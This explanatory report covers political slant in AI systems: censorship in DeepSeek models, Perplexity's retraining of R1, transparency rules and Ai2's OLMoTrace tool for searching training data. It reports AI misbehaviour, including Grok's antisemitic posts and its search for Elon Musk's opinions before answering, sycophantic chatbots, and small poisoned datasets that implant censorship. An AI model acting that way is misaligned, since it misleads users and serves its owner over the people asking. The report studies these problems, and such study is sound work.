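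Evidence from real workplaces would help settle this, but the hiring experiment's senior author, Aylin Caliskan, said that privacy concerns make access to real hiring data "almost impossible." An employer could run its own test by hiding the AI's advice from a random half of its reviewers and comparing the candidates each half selects.

### Do warnings and labels protect users?

One common answer to biased AI is to tell users about the bias, and they need to be told because few notice it. In a study by Jakesch and colleagues, only 10% of participants who already shared the assistant's opinion thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

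The best test of a warning comes from a later study by some of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in all. In the first, a biased writing assistant moved opinions on standardised testing by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than a plain list of the same arguments did. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions.

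Weeks before the task in the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. They told some participants before the task that the assistant was biased, and told others right after it. Neither message reduced the shift in their opinions.

Noticing the bias unaided didn't seem to help either. In Fisher and colleagues' study, 54% of the people who used a biased chatbot recognised the bias, and they were swayed about as much as those who didn't. This is weaker evidence than the warning experiment, because noticing wasn't randomly assigned. The most blatantly biased conversations may have been both the easiest to recognise and the most influential, which would hide any protection from recognising the bias.

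The same caution applies to knowledge of AI, which Fisher and colleagues recommend as a defence. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people shifted their opinions less on conservative topics, but this was the only clearly significant result among several comparisons, and participants rated their own knowledge. People who consider themselves experts may differ in other ways, such as how firmly they hold their opinions.

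Labels that only identify content as AI-generated have inconsistent effects. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026), attributing biased statements about men and women to an AI rather than a person did not significantly change people's judgements of the statements. In the face task, the AI label made people more likely to defer, while in the research by Nakano and colleagues it made a text's source seem less trustworthy. The effect probably depends on whether people expect a machine to be good at the task. People also can't learn from a "made by AI" label which way the output is biased.

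There is also little evidence that training reviewers helps. In the hiring experiment, some participants first took an implicit association test, which used reaction times to measure unconscious associations between race and status. The university's press release says taking the test reduced bias by 13%, but the paper calls the difference a trend, and none of the direct comparisons behind it was statistically significant. People who rated the AI's advice as poor still followed it to some extent.

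Disclosure may still be useful despite these results. Williams-Ceci has proposed that a warning beside each biased suggestion might work better than one at the start. But the participants who received warnings knew more about an assistant's hidden instructions than most users ever will, and that knowledge didn't protect them. Publishing a system prompt is therefore likely to do more good through auditors and journalists, who can press the developer to change it, than through users who read it and keep using the assistant.

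Correcting the model avoids the problem, and the dot experiment suggests that people who use an accurate system become more accurate themselves. But users may not want the correction. Röttger and colleagues found that writers objected to many of the ways AI misrepresented them but preferred the AI's text even after learning about the distortions. When the researchers trained reward models to reduce those distortions, users accepted less of the text. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a similar finding, that flattering chatbots made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict but more trusting of the chatbot. A company that tunes its model to please users could therefore strengthen the bias.

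## Political slant in DeepSeek and Grok

A developer can also tune a model to suit a government or the company's owner. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its models but not their training data. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, began publishing the system prompts of its chatbot Grok in May 2025, but not its training data or the weights of the model then in use. Outsiders could therefore examine DeepSeek's models directly, but could examine little more of Grok than its system prompts.

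### What DeepSeek refuses to discuss

Chinese law gives developers a reason to restrict political answers. Since August 2023, rules have required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment before launch. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) tested whether models reflect such pressure by asking nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They based the questions on events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages.

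When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of the time. Three older Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

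Gaps in Chinese-language training text could explain some of this, since decades of censorship have removed a lot of material from the Chinese internet. But then the language of the question should matter more than who built the model. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between Chinese and American models was much larger. The Chinese models also refused far less often on 30 less sensitive questions, so they weren't simply worse at answering. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least. But its academic origins may be the reason, and Pan and Xu say their study can't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

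### Slant in the weights and filters in the service

Pan and Xu used the developers' services, where a refusal can come from the model or from a separate filter that the company runs. Open weights let researchers tell the two apart, because they can run the downloaded model on their own computers without the company's filters. Any refusals that remain must come from the model.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied R1, a model DeepSeek released in January 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. To separate political censorship from ordinary safety refusals, they collected 10,030 questions that R1 wouldn't answer properly but that three American models did not flag as unsafe. An existing set of 1,156 questions on sensitive Chinese topics was little use for this, because OpenAI's o3-mini also refused about 83% of them, many of which asked for something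 harmful.

R1 skipped its reasoning on these questions and gave a stock reply. Only 2.7% of the replies were open refusals. The rest praised China in scripted language, such as a statement that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. A test that counts only refusals would miss nearly all of these replies. The researchers then wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and on 86 of them R1 gave a stock reply or a refusal more than 90% of the time. It showed no sign of censorship when they asked it to summarise or translate articles on the same subjects.

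The companies' web chatbots blocked many questions that the downloaded models answered. QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions when the researchers ran it themselves, but its official website blocked many more. Most of its censorship was therefore added by the website, while R1 also had a lot built into its weights. Publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal the website's filters, so outsiders still can't inspect them.

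The weights also don't show which stage of training produced the slant. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, refused or gave stock replies to 13.4% of the 10,030 questions. This suggests that much of R1's censorship came from its own later training, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers had chosen questions that R1 failed.

A model can learn such behaviour from very little data. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples and trained a small Alibaba model on them. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its maths and science scores hardly fell. A developer could add 30 such examples on purpose, or include them by accident when training on another model's answers.

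Only the training data could show which had happened, and DeepSeek describes its data in general terms. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying it trained the base version of V3 only on web pages and e-books, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Researchers can learn more when the data are public. The *Nature* study of state-controlled media searched CulturaX, an open training collection, for Chinese propaganda. Fortune (2026) reports that the same study found Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. Some state influence can therefore reach a model through ordinary web text without its developer deciding to include it.

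### The American government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The rates were still fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 matched such narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models.

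These rates are far below the 90% that Naseh and colleagues found on most topics, but the two tests measured different things. CAISI counted agreement with misleading narratives, so a plain refusal would not count. Naseh and colleagues counted any failure to answer normally, and they drew their topics largely from material already censored in China. V3.1 is also a different model from R1.

CAISI has a political interest in its findings. In the same announcement, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. That interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, and academic studies found a slant in the same direction. But describing a rise from 3% to 12% as "four times as many" makes it sound more alarming than the percentages do.

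Testing only in English can also miss most of the slant. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (December 2025) found that the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and fewer in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these figures can't be compared with September's. The centre's most recent evaluation of a DeepSeek model, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026), covers capability and cost but not censorship.

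### Perplexity's attempt to remove it

Anyone with the weights can try to train the slant away. Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried this with R1 in early 2025 and released the result as R1 1776. According to the company's account, reproduced in Ollama's *r1-1776*, experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity then collected 40,000 user prompts about them, paired the prompts with factual answers and trained R1 on the pairs. In its model card, *R1 1776*, Perplexity says it tested the model on more than 1,000 sensitive examples and found that its reasoning was as good as before.

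After the retraining, R1 1776 gave no stock replies or refusals when Naseh and colleagues put all 10,030 of their questions to it through Perplexity's service. But its answers were often less accurate than the original R1's, according to two language models that compared them on 600 of the questions, using answers the original gave once the researchers had bypassed its censorship. OpenAI's o3 judged the original more accurate 62.5% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 58% of the time. For example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Language models make factual mistakes when judging too, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

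One of Perplexity's own examples has a similar weakness. When asked how a declaration of independence by Taiwan might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, the original R1 repeated the Chinese government's position. R1 1776 gave a useful analysis of the risks but concluded that the shares would "almost certainly plummet", which no one could know.

The censorship also came back when R1 1776 was compressed. Companies often compress a model by storing each weight with less precision, which makes it cheaper to run and normally changes its behaviour little. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters. The full-precision version answered questions on sensitive Chinese topics, but the compressed one refused ten groups of them, including questions about Tiananmen Square. A Perplexity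 engineer confirmed that the company had tested the full-precision version but was serving customers the compressed one. Perplexity had fixed this by April 8, 2025.

The retraining may therefore have hidden the old behaviour without fully erasing it, so a small loss of precision was enough to bring it back. Because the weights were public, outsiders could compare the two versions and find the problem. The case also shows that an audit has to test the version customers use.

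### What other products inherit

A company that builds on DeepSeek's weights may not know what its product will refuse to discuss. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. A travel company might never think to test the model on political topics, so it could miss refusals like this one.

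The slant can affect computer code too. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* cites research by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that R1 normally wrote insecure code about 19% of the time, but about 27% of the time when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. This may well be a side effect of political training, since the Chinese government has no obvious reason to want it.

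Researchers disagree about how easily developers can remove the slant. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the built-in "guidance", the Chinese Communist Party's term for steering public opinion. But in July 2026 the company CTGT trained a new model on the output of a DeepSeek model. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the new model's answer stated that evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities", which the DeepSeek model's answer had denied.

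Results also conflict for the six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. Naseh and colleagues found censorship in at most 0.3% of these models' answers. But Rager and colleagues found that one of the six, a 70-billion-parameter model built on Meta's Llama, refused a wide range of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The two studies used different questions and different methods to look for refusals, and neither resolves the conflict. A company that adapts one of these models would have to test its own version in each language its customers use.

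### Grok's instructions become public

On May 14, 2025, Grok's account on X, Musk's social network, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The idea that white South Africans are victims of a genocide is a conspiracy theory, and Musk had made similar claims. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt that directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. It didn't name the person.

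It was the second such incident that year. In February, users had found that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI had blamed that instruction on an employee too. After the May incident, the company began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and can see every change to a file. It also promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

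Because xAI had published Grok's system prompt, outsiders could see in early July that the company had added a line telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. xAI deleted posts and removed the line, and the removal was also publicly visible.

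Four days later, xAI blamed old instructions rather than the new line, which had seemed the likely cause. It said that an update to other code had restored these instructions for 16 hours. They told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". According to xAI, this led Grok to echo extremist posts, and the underlying model was not at fault. If so, anyone reading the current official prompt would not have seen the discontinued instructions that Grok was following.

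Nobody outside xAI could check this account, because the company had published neither the model nor its training data. The historian Angus Johnston objected that in one widely shared case Grok had introduced the antisemitism itself, with no bigoted post earlier in the conversation. Permitting a model to be politically incorrect also doesn't amount to instructing it to praise Hitler, so Grok's training may have contributed too. In June, Musk had asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in training Grok. To find out whether training contributed, a researcher would need to run the same model with and without the suspect instructions, then search its training data for similar material.

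Grok 4, which came out the day after the antisemitic posts, gave clearer evidence that a slant can arise without an instruction. When users asked for its opinion on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this behavior and found no instruction for it in the system prompt. xAI later explained that the model, which could identify its maker but had no opinion of its own, searched for what the company or Musk had said. The company then added an instruction to the published prompt to base answers on independent analysis, but reading the prompt could not have revealed why the model searched for Musk's views.

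### What xAI released afterwards

In August 2025 xAI released the weights of Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year. Researchers can study that model the way they studied R1, but it is older than the one that wrote the July posts. The company has also published model cards, short documents describing a model and its safety tests. But xAI tied with the image company Midjourney for the lowest score, 14 out of 100, in the 2025 transparency index by Wan and colleagues.

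### Why measures of neutrality disagree

*Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) reports a test from March 2025, before Grok's May and July incidents, in which DeepSeek, Grok, GPT-4o and a model from the French company Mistral rated six world leaders on a five-point scale. The models did not consistently favor their home countries. DeepSeek rated France's president, Emmanuel Macron, above China's leader, Xi Jinping, and rated Taiwan and Japan highest among the countries and regions tested. Mistral's model rated Macron no higher than the other models did. Grok gave the lowest ratings on average but rated Volodymyr Zelensky very highly, contrary to Musk's stated views at the time.

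Yet DeepSeek also rated Xi significantly higher than the other three models did, especially in the simplified Chinese script used in mainland China. Whether it favours Xi therefore depends on whether its rating of him is compared with its ratings of other leaders or with other models' ratings of him. Suppose DeepSeek gives Macron 4.0 and Xi 3.3, while the other models give Macron 4.0 and Xi 2.0 (invented numbers). DeepSeek then rates Xi 0.7 points lower than Macron, but 1.3 points higher than the other models rate him. Neither difference shows what a neutral rating of Xi would be.

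Chang and colleagues also read DeepSeek's written reasoning, which included a plan to acknowledge Xi's role in China's development "while avoiding commentary on domestic policies". They treat this as direct evidence of a rule. It is good evidence that the model had learned to avoid the subject, but a model can produce such a sentence without receiving an explicit instruction.

Comparing more models doesn't produce a neutral standard either. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and measured how positive the descriptions were. The results differed between models from Arabic countries, China, Russia and the West, and between languages. American models also differed from one another on progressive values, so even they don't provide a single standard.

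Another approach is to compare how a model treats opposing requests, such as one for an essay in favour of a tax cut and one for an essay against it. Anthropic tested even-handedness with paired prompts of this kind and, according to Fortune, reported a score of 94% for Claude. Grok 4 scored 96% in the same results, from November 2025. A model could score well on this test and still look up its owner's opinion when a user asks for the model's own view, because the test doesn't measure how models respond to that question.

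Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. If one user asks for evidence that Joe Biden won the 2020 American election and another asks for evidence that Donald Trump won it, two equally confident answers would be balanced, but the one supporting Trump's victory would be false. Refusing both requests would also be balanced, but it would help neither user. Fisher and colleagues found that even their neutral chatbot shifted its users' opinions.

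### The American rules on "unbiased" AI

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires federal agencies to buy language models only if they follow two principles. Truth-seeking requires accurate answers to factual questions and an admission of uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Ideological neutrality bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

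The order lets vendors show they are open about such judgements by disclosing system prompts, specifications, evaluations or other documents. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 requires vendors to supply at least an acceptable use policy, a card describing the model, system or data, materials that help people use the product, and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, including details of training and testing, but the guidance discourages them from demanding the model's weights. Vendors give these documents to the agency that buys the product and don't have to publish them.

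Supporters see the order as a customer's reasonable demand for accurate tools. It mentions a model, clearly Google's Gemini, that changed the race or sex of historical figures. It also governs only what agencies buy, whereas the Chinese rules apply before a company can offer a service to the public.

Critics reply that the order is itself partisan, because it singles out only one ideology: diversity, equity and inclusion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the order would pressure companies to abandon efforts to reduce bias in models the public uses. This is a real risk, because a company may find it cheaper to change its main model than to maintain a separate one for the government. A vague rule also makes companies guess what officials will object to, and the safest choice is usually whatever pleases the current administration.

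Grok became an early test of the order. In August 2025, a coalition led by the consumer group Public Citizen asked the budget office to bar Grok from federal use, arguing that it failed the administration's standard. The next month, the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for other agencies, offered them Grok for 42 cents per agency.

The disclosure rules are easier to apply than the neutrality principle, because an agency can check whether it has received a document. But Grok's published prompt didn't explain why Grok searched for Musk's opinions, and a vendor could hand over an accurate prompt without knowing how its model would behave. So agencies also need to test the products they buy. NIST says CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration to support evaluation when the government buys AI. Those tests would be more convincing if CAISI published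 its questions after use and tested American models as rigorously as it has tested Chinese ones.

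## Fully open models and published records of training

Olmo is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research organisation in Seattle. Anyone can search its training data for the source of a slant, which nobody outside DeepSeek or xAI can do with those companies' data. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 released the third version's weights, the data for every stage of training, the code, the evaluations and the training logs. It also released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training.

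### How OLMoTrace searches the training data

The data behind one earlier model, OLMo 2 32B, run to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, far too many for anyone to read. In April 2025 Ai2 launched OLMoTrace, a tool that looks for pieces of a model's answer in its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and can't be made longer without losing the match. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence.
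2. Keep the most distinctive stretches, one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. Fetch up to ten training documents that contain each stretch, picking at random if there are more.
4. Merge stretches that overlap, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how closely their wording fits the whole question and answer, and highlight the best matches most strongly.

The first step relies on an index that Ai2 prepares in advance. The index lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. To look up a phrase, the software goes to the middle of the list, works out which half the phrase belongs in, and repeats the process within that half. Halving 4.6 trillion entries about 42 times leaves one. The entries around that point share the most text with the phrase, so a single lookup gives the longest match. In a test on 98 conversations,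 the first three steps took about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens.

For the second step, the software multiplies together how common each token is in the training data and keeps the stretches with the lowest results. Suppose "of" makes up 2% of all tokens and "the" 5%, while "Space" makes up 0.005% and "Needle" 0.001%. (These numbers are invented.)

"of the": 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

"Space Needle": 0.00005 × 0.00001 = 0.0000000005

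The tool would drop the first phrase and keep the second. Long passages also get low scores, because each extra token multiplies the score by a small number.

The documents it displays are often only loosely relevant. On a relevance scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o rated the top document 1.82 on average and the top five 1.50. A human expert's ratings had mostly agreed with GPT-4o's.

### A false date and its source

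Ai2's best published example concerns a model's false statement about itself. Liu (2025), in *Going beyond open data*, reports that OLMo 2 13B gave August 2023 as the end of its knowledge, although the bulk of its training text ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the August date in some of the model's post-training examples, so the model had probably learned the date from them. Ai2 then removed material containing such dates from the post-training data of the larger 32B model.

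The likely source is in the post-training data, which make up only about 0.03% of the tokens used to train the 32B model. Someone who searched only the bulk web text would have missed it. Many developers who describe their web data say little about their post-training data.

Liu doesn't report whether the 32B model went on to give the right date, and the correction didn't fix the copies of the 13B model that people had already downloaded. Ai2 found the error itself, and any closed developer could run the same search on its own data in private, so the case is better evidence for keeping searchable records than for publishing them.

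Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes a study, based partly on Olmo, which found that models often give a knowledge cutoff that doesn't match the information they contain.

### Why a match doesn't prove the cause

Liu and colleagues warn that a document matching a model's answer is not necessarily the cause of that answer or evidence that it is true. A falsehood copied from an unreliable site would match as well as a fact copied from an encyclopedia. If a sentence appears on thousands of pages, the model may have learned it from any one of them or from many together.

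Anthropic studied how a Claude model adds 36 and 59, and traced the answer to complex processes inside the model. Ai2 found the same sum, with its answer, several times in Olmo's training data, according to the technology news site GeekWire. This match doesn't show whether Olmo memorised the answer or learned to add.

OLMoTrace can also miss the real source, because it looks only for identical wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below another method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many other files also contained. Paraphrase and translation should cause the same problem with propaganda, just as DC Weekly's AI rewriting defeated ordinary web searches.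 So if a model repeats a planted story and OLMoTrace finds nothing, the model may have invented the story or learned it from a differently worded source.

Word-for-word matches may also reveal little about a model's judgements. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on OLMo 2 32B's answers to moral questions. Of the matching text, 86% was in the model's reasoning and about 1% in its final decisions. Decisions are far shorter than reasoning, which could explain much of that difference, but the overlap was low overall.

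To establish a cause, researchers have to change the training data and observe the effect. Ai2 describes an experiment in which researchers, including one at KAIST in South Korea, took Olmo models from early, middle and late in training and added new facts about every 100 steps. They left the rest of each batch of data unchanged, so they could trace any difference to the new fact. The model's confidence in a fact jumped when it was trained on that fact, faded as training continued, and jumped again when the fact was repeated. The model memorised exact repeats quickly, but also forgot them faster than paraphrases.

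In LLM grooming, a network that copies one article to 150 sites may therefore be using the less durable method, although its translations might work more like paraphrases. The experiment didn't test propaganda, so this is only a guess.

A model that learns a false claim doesn't always act on it. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained models on documents that gave false capital cities, then had them play a game in which they picked a card with a capital on it. A model could give the false answer to every direct question and still use it in only a minority of its decisions. A model could also answer correctly and then pick the wrong card. Audits that rely only on direct questions could therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect of planted material.

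### What outsiders have found in Olmo's data

The better argument for publishing the data comes from the work of Goodfire, a company outside Ai2 that studies the inner workings of AI models. In September 2026 Ai2 described how Goodfire had examined Olmo's preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers that developers use in post-training. This stage had made Olmo more capable but also more willing to fulfil harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions disguised as fiction.

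Goodfire traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. It then changed the training data and compared the result with Ai2's official checkpoints to measure whether the problem shrank without loss of the model's general gains. This goes further than a text match because it tests the effect of changing the data. The method also found behaviour that researchers would be unlikely to test for, including a greater willingness to write fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills fish.

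Goodfire's work concerned lost refusals rather than false claims. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) comes closer to false claims by studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It scored examples from many open datasets by how strongly they pointed towards sycophancy in the activations of a small Olmo 3 model. Some ordinary-looking material, such as exercises in summarising and rewriting text, scored high. In OpenHermes, a collection of general instructions and answers, 24% of the sampled examples were among the highest-scoring 2.5% of all samples. The scores can help a developer choose which examples to investigate, but the developer would still have to retrain a model without them to find out how much they matter.

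Problems have been found more often than they have been corrected. Ai2 removed the false dates, and LAION removed links to abuse images, but Goodfire's changes were experiments. The studies of Stable Diffusion's captions and of African American English in training text suggested causes of bias, but no one has retrained a major model in response.

### How far fully open models lag behind

Fully open models are a subset of open-weight models, so they must trail the closed leaders by at least the three months that Raschka measured for the best open-weight model. The gap is probably much larger. In September, Mozilla put the best open-weight model only three points behind the closed leader on a general index, but none of the notable releases it checked met the open-source definition's standard for describing training data.

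According to Ai2, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think was the strongest fully open reasoning model in December 2025. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on November 30, 2026, presents five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, meant for studying how models learn rather than for competing with the strongest models. They are cheap enough for a university to retrain many times. But a cause of bias that researchers find in a model of this size may not work the same way in the much larger models most people use.

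### What the large companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, with one point for each they meet. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use. A company meets one indicator if any third party has direct access to the training data, and another if it describes the data well enough for outsiders to recreate them.

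Wan and colleagues approached 23 companies and scored 13. Seven supplied their own reports, and the researchers gathered information on the other six, partly with AI agents whose findings they checked by hand. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December.

The companies added in 2025 can't explain the whole fall, because six that were already in the index also lost points:

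| Company | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Mistral | 37 |
| Meta | 29 |
| OpenAI | 14 |
| Google | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Amazon | 2 |

The rewritten indicators may account for most of the small losses. But in 2025 even AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy used in training, which it had disclosed in 2024.

The scores also reflect how much effort companies put into the index. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, and much of the rise in 2024 came from companies publishing information at the researchers' request. Public pressure can evidently produce disclosure, but the fall in scores a year later suggests that pressure alone doesn't sustain it.

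### The first filings under the new laws

Since August 2, 2025, the EU has required developers of new models to publish a summary of their training content. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for these summaries. The six-page form asks for general information about the model, the sources of its data, and how the developer respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. It is mainly meant to help people enforce their rights over their work and personal data, so it isn't designed for tracing a false claim or a stereotype.

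*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* graded the four summaries it had found, plus a similar document from Microsoft, on up to 242 points:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | B+ | C+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
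| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

In its document, Microsoft answered a question about whether public data had gone into Phi-4 by writing that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft hadn't labelled the document as the official summary, so the company may not have intended it to meet the requirement. In January, Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working to understand the rules.

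A good grade means that a developer filled in the form well, but doesn't necessarily mean that it revealed much. Bria did well partly because it uses only licensed data, and the form requires little information about such data. Bielik is an adapted Mistral model, so even a perfect account of the data SpeakLeash added would not explain most of what the model learned. Apertus, which got the best grades, is a fully open model whose data people can examine without relying on the form.

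California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all done so by that day, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. OpenAI and Anthropic both said their data may include copyrighted material, according to *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, an entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. Anthropic added that personal information gets in as a by-product of collecting public web pages. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the two companies' filings as broad and well short of details about particular datasets. Disclosures this general would not help anyone find the source of a biased answer.

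xAI sued to block the law three days before it took effect. The law firm Mintz (2026) reports its claims that the law takes trade secrets without compensation, forces companies to speak and is too vague. The company that had published Grok's system prompts after a scandal thus went to court to avoid even a summary of its training data. The case has since reached an appeals court. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from an advocacy group that supports the law, expected a decision by the end of 2026.

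### Reasons to keep training data private

Copyright is probably the strongest reason for companies not to disclose their training data. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one case, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. A company that published its training data would give future plaintiffs a searchable list of their works. This legal risk is real, but it is highest for companies that used material they had no right to, so it is a poor argument for secrecy from the public's point of view.

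Privacy is a harder objection to dismiss when developers release training data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could make personal information, copyrighted text and toxic material in the data easier to find. Someone's address on a forgotten web page is fairly obscure until a tool shows it beside a chatbot's answer. The abuse images in LAION's data were a far worse case of the same problem. A developer can reduce the risk by letting approved researchers search the data without releasing copies, but this gives up some of the independence that makes open data valuable.

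Competition is another reason for secrecy, since a good selection of data can take years to assemble. CAIDP objects that much of what xAI calls proprietary is material it obtained from other people. That weakens any claim to own the contents, but the selection and filtering could still be valuable. Yet secrecy isn't commercially necessary for every company. The three highest scorers in the 2025 index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, whose legal departments may well want to know what is in a model.

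Searching the training data costs relatively little. Ai2 runs OLMoTrace on one rented server with 40 terabytes of fast storage and no specialised AI chips. Checking the data for illegal or private material before release probably costs more.

Publication could also help propagandists. With a closed model, they can only guess which of their pages survived the developer's filters, but they could search Olmo's data and plant more material on the sites that got through. They can already learn a good deal from Common Crawl's public index. Publication gives propagandists the advantage if only they search the data. Defenders can run the same searches, though, and have more to gain, because a developer who finds planted pages can remove them before training the next model.

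### Who would act on the information?

In 2018, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made the best-known argument against relying on disclosure. They argued that people can see inside a system without understanding it or being able to change it, and that disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on what it reveals. Disclosure can even hide things, when an organisation releases so much material that nobody can find the important part. Releasing 4.6 trillion tokens without a search tool would come close to that.

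California's law is open to this criticism. It includes no specific penalty, according to Davis+Gilbert, and its summaries give an auditor almost nothing to test. The EU has stronger enforcement powers. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These powers may prove more useful for accountability than the public summaries, because the office can request information that the summary form doesn't require.

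But power is also of little use without information. Goodfire had no authority over Ai2, but it found the faulty preference pairs because it could read them, and it could test a remedy because it had the checkpoints and the training code. A regulator with only a six-page summary of Olmo's data could have threatened a fine but could not have found those pairs. A regulator could instead require developers to give auditors the same access confidentially, but this would exclude outsiders whom nobody had thought to invite.
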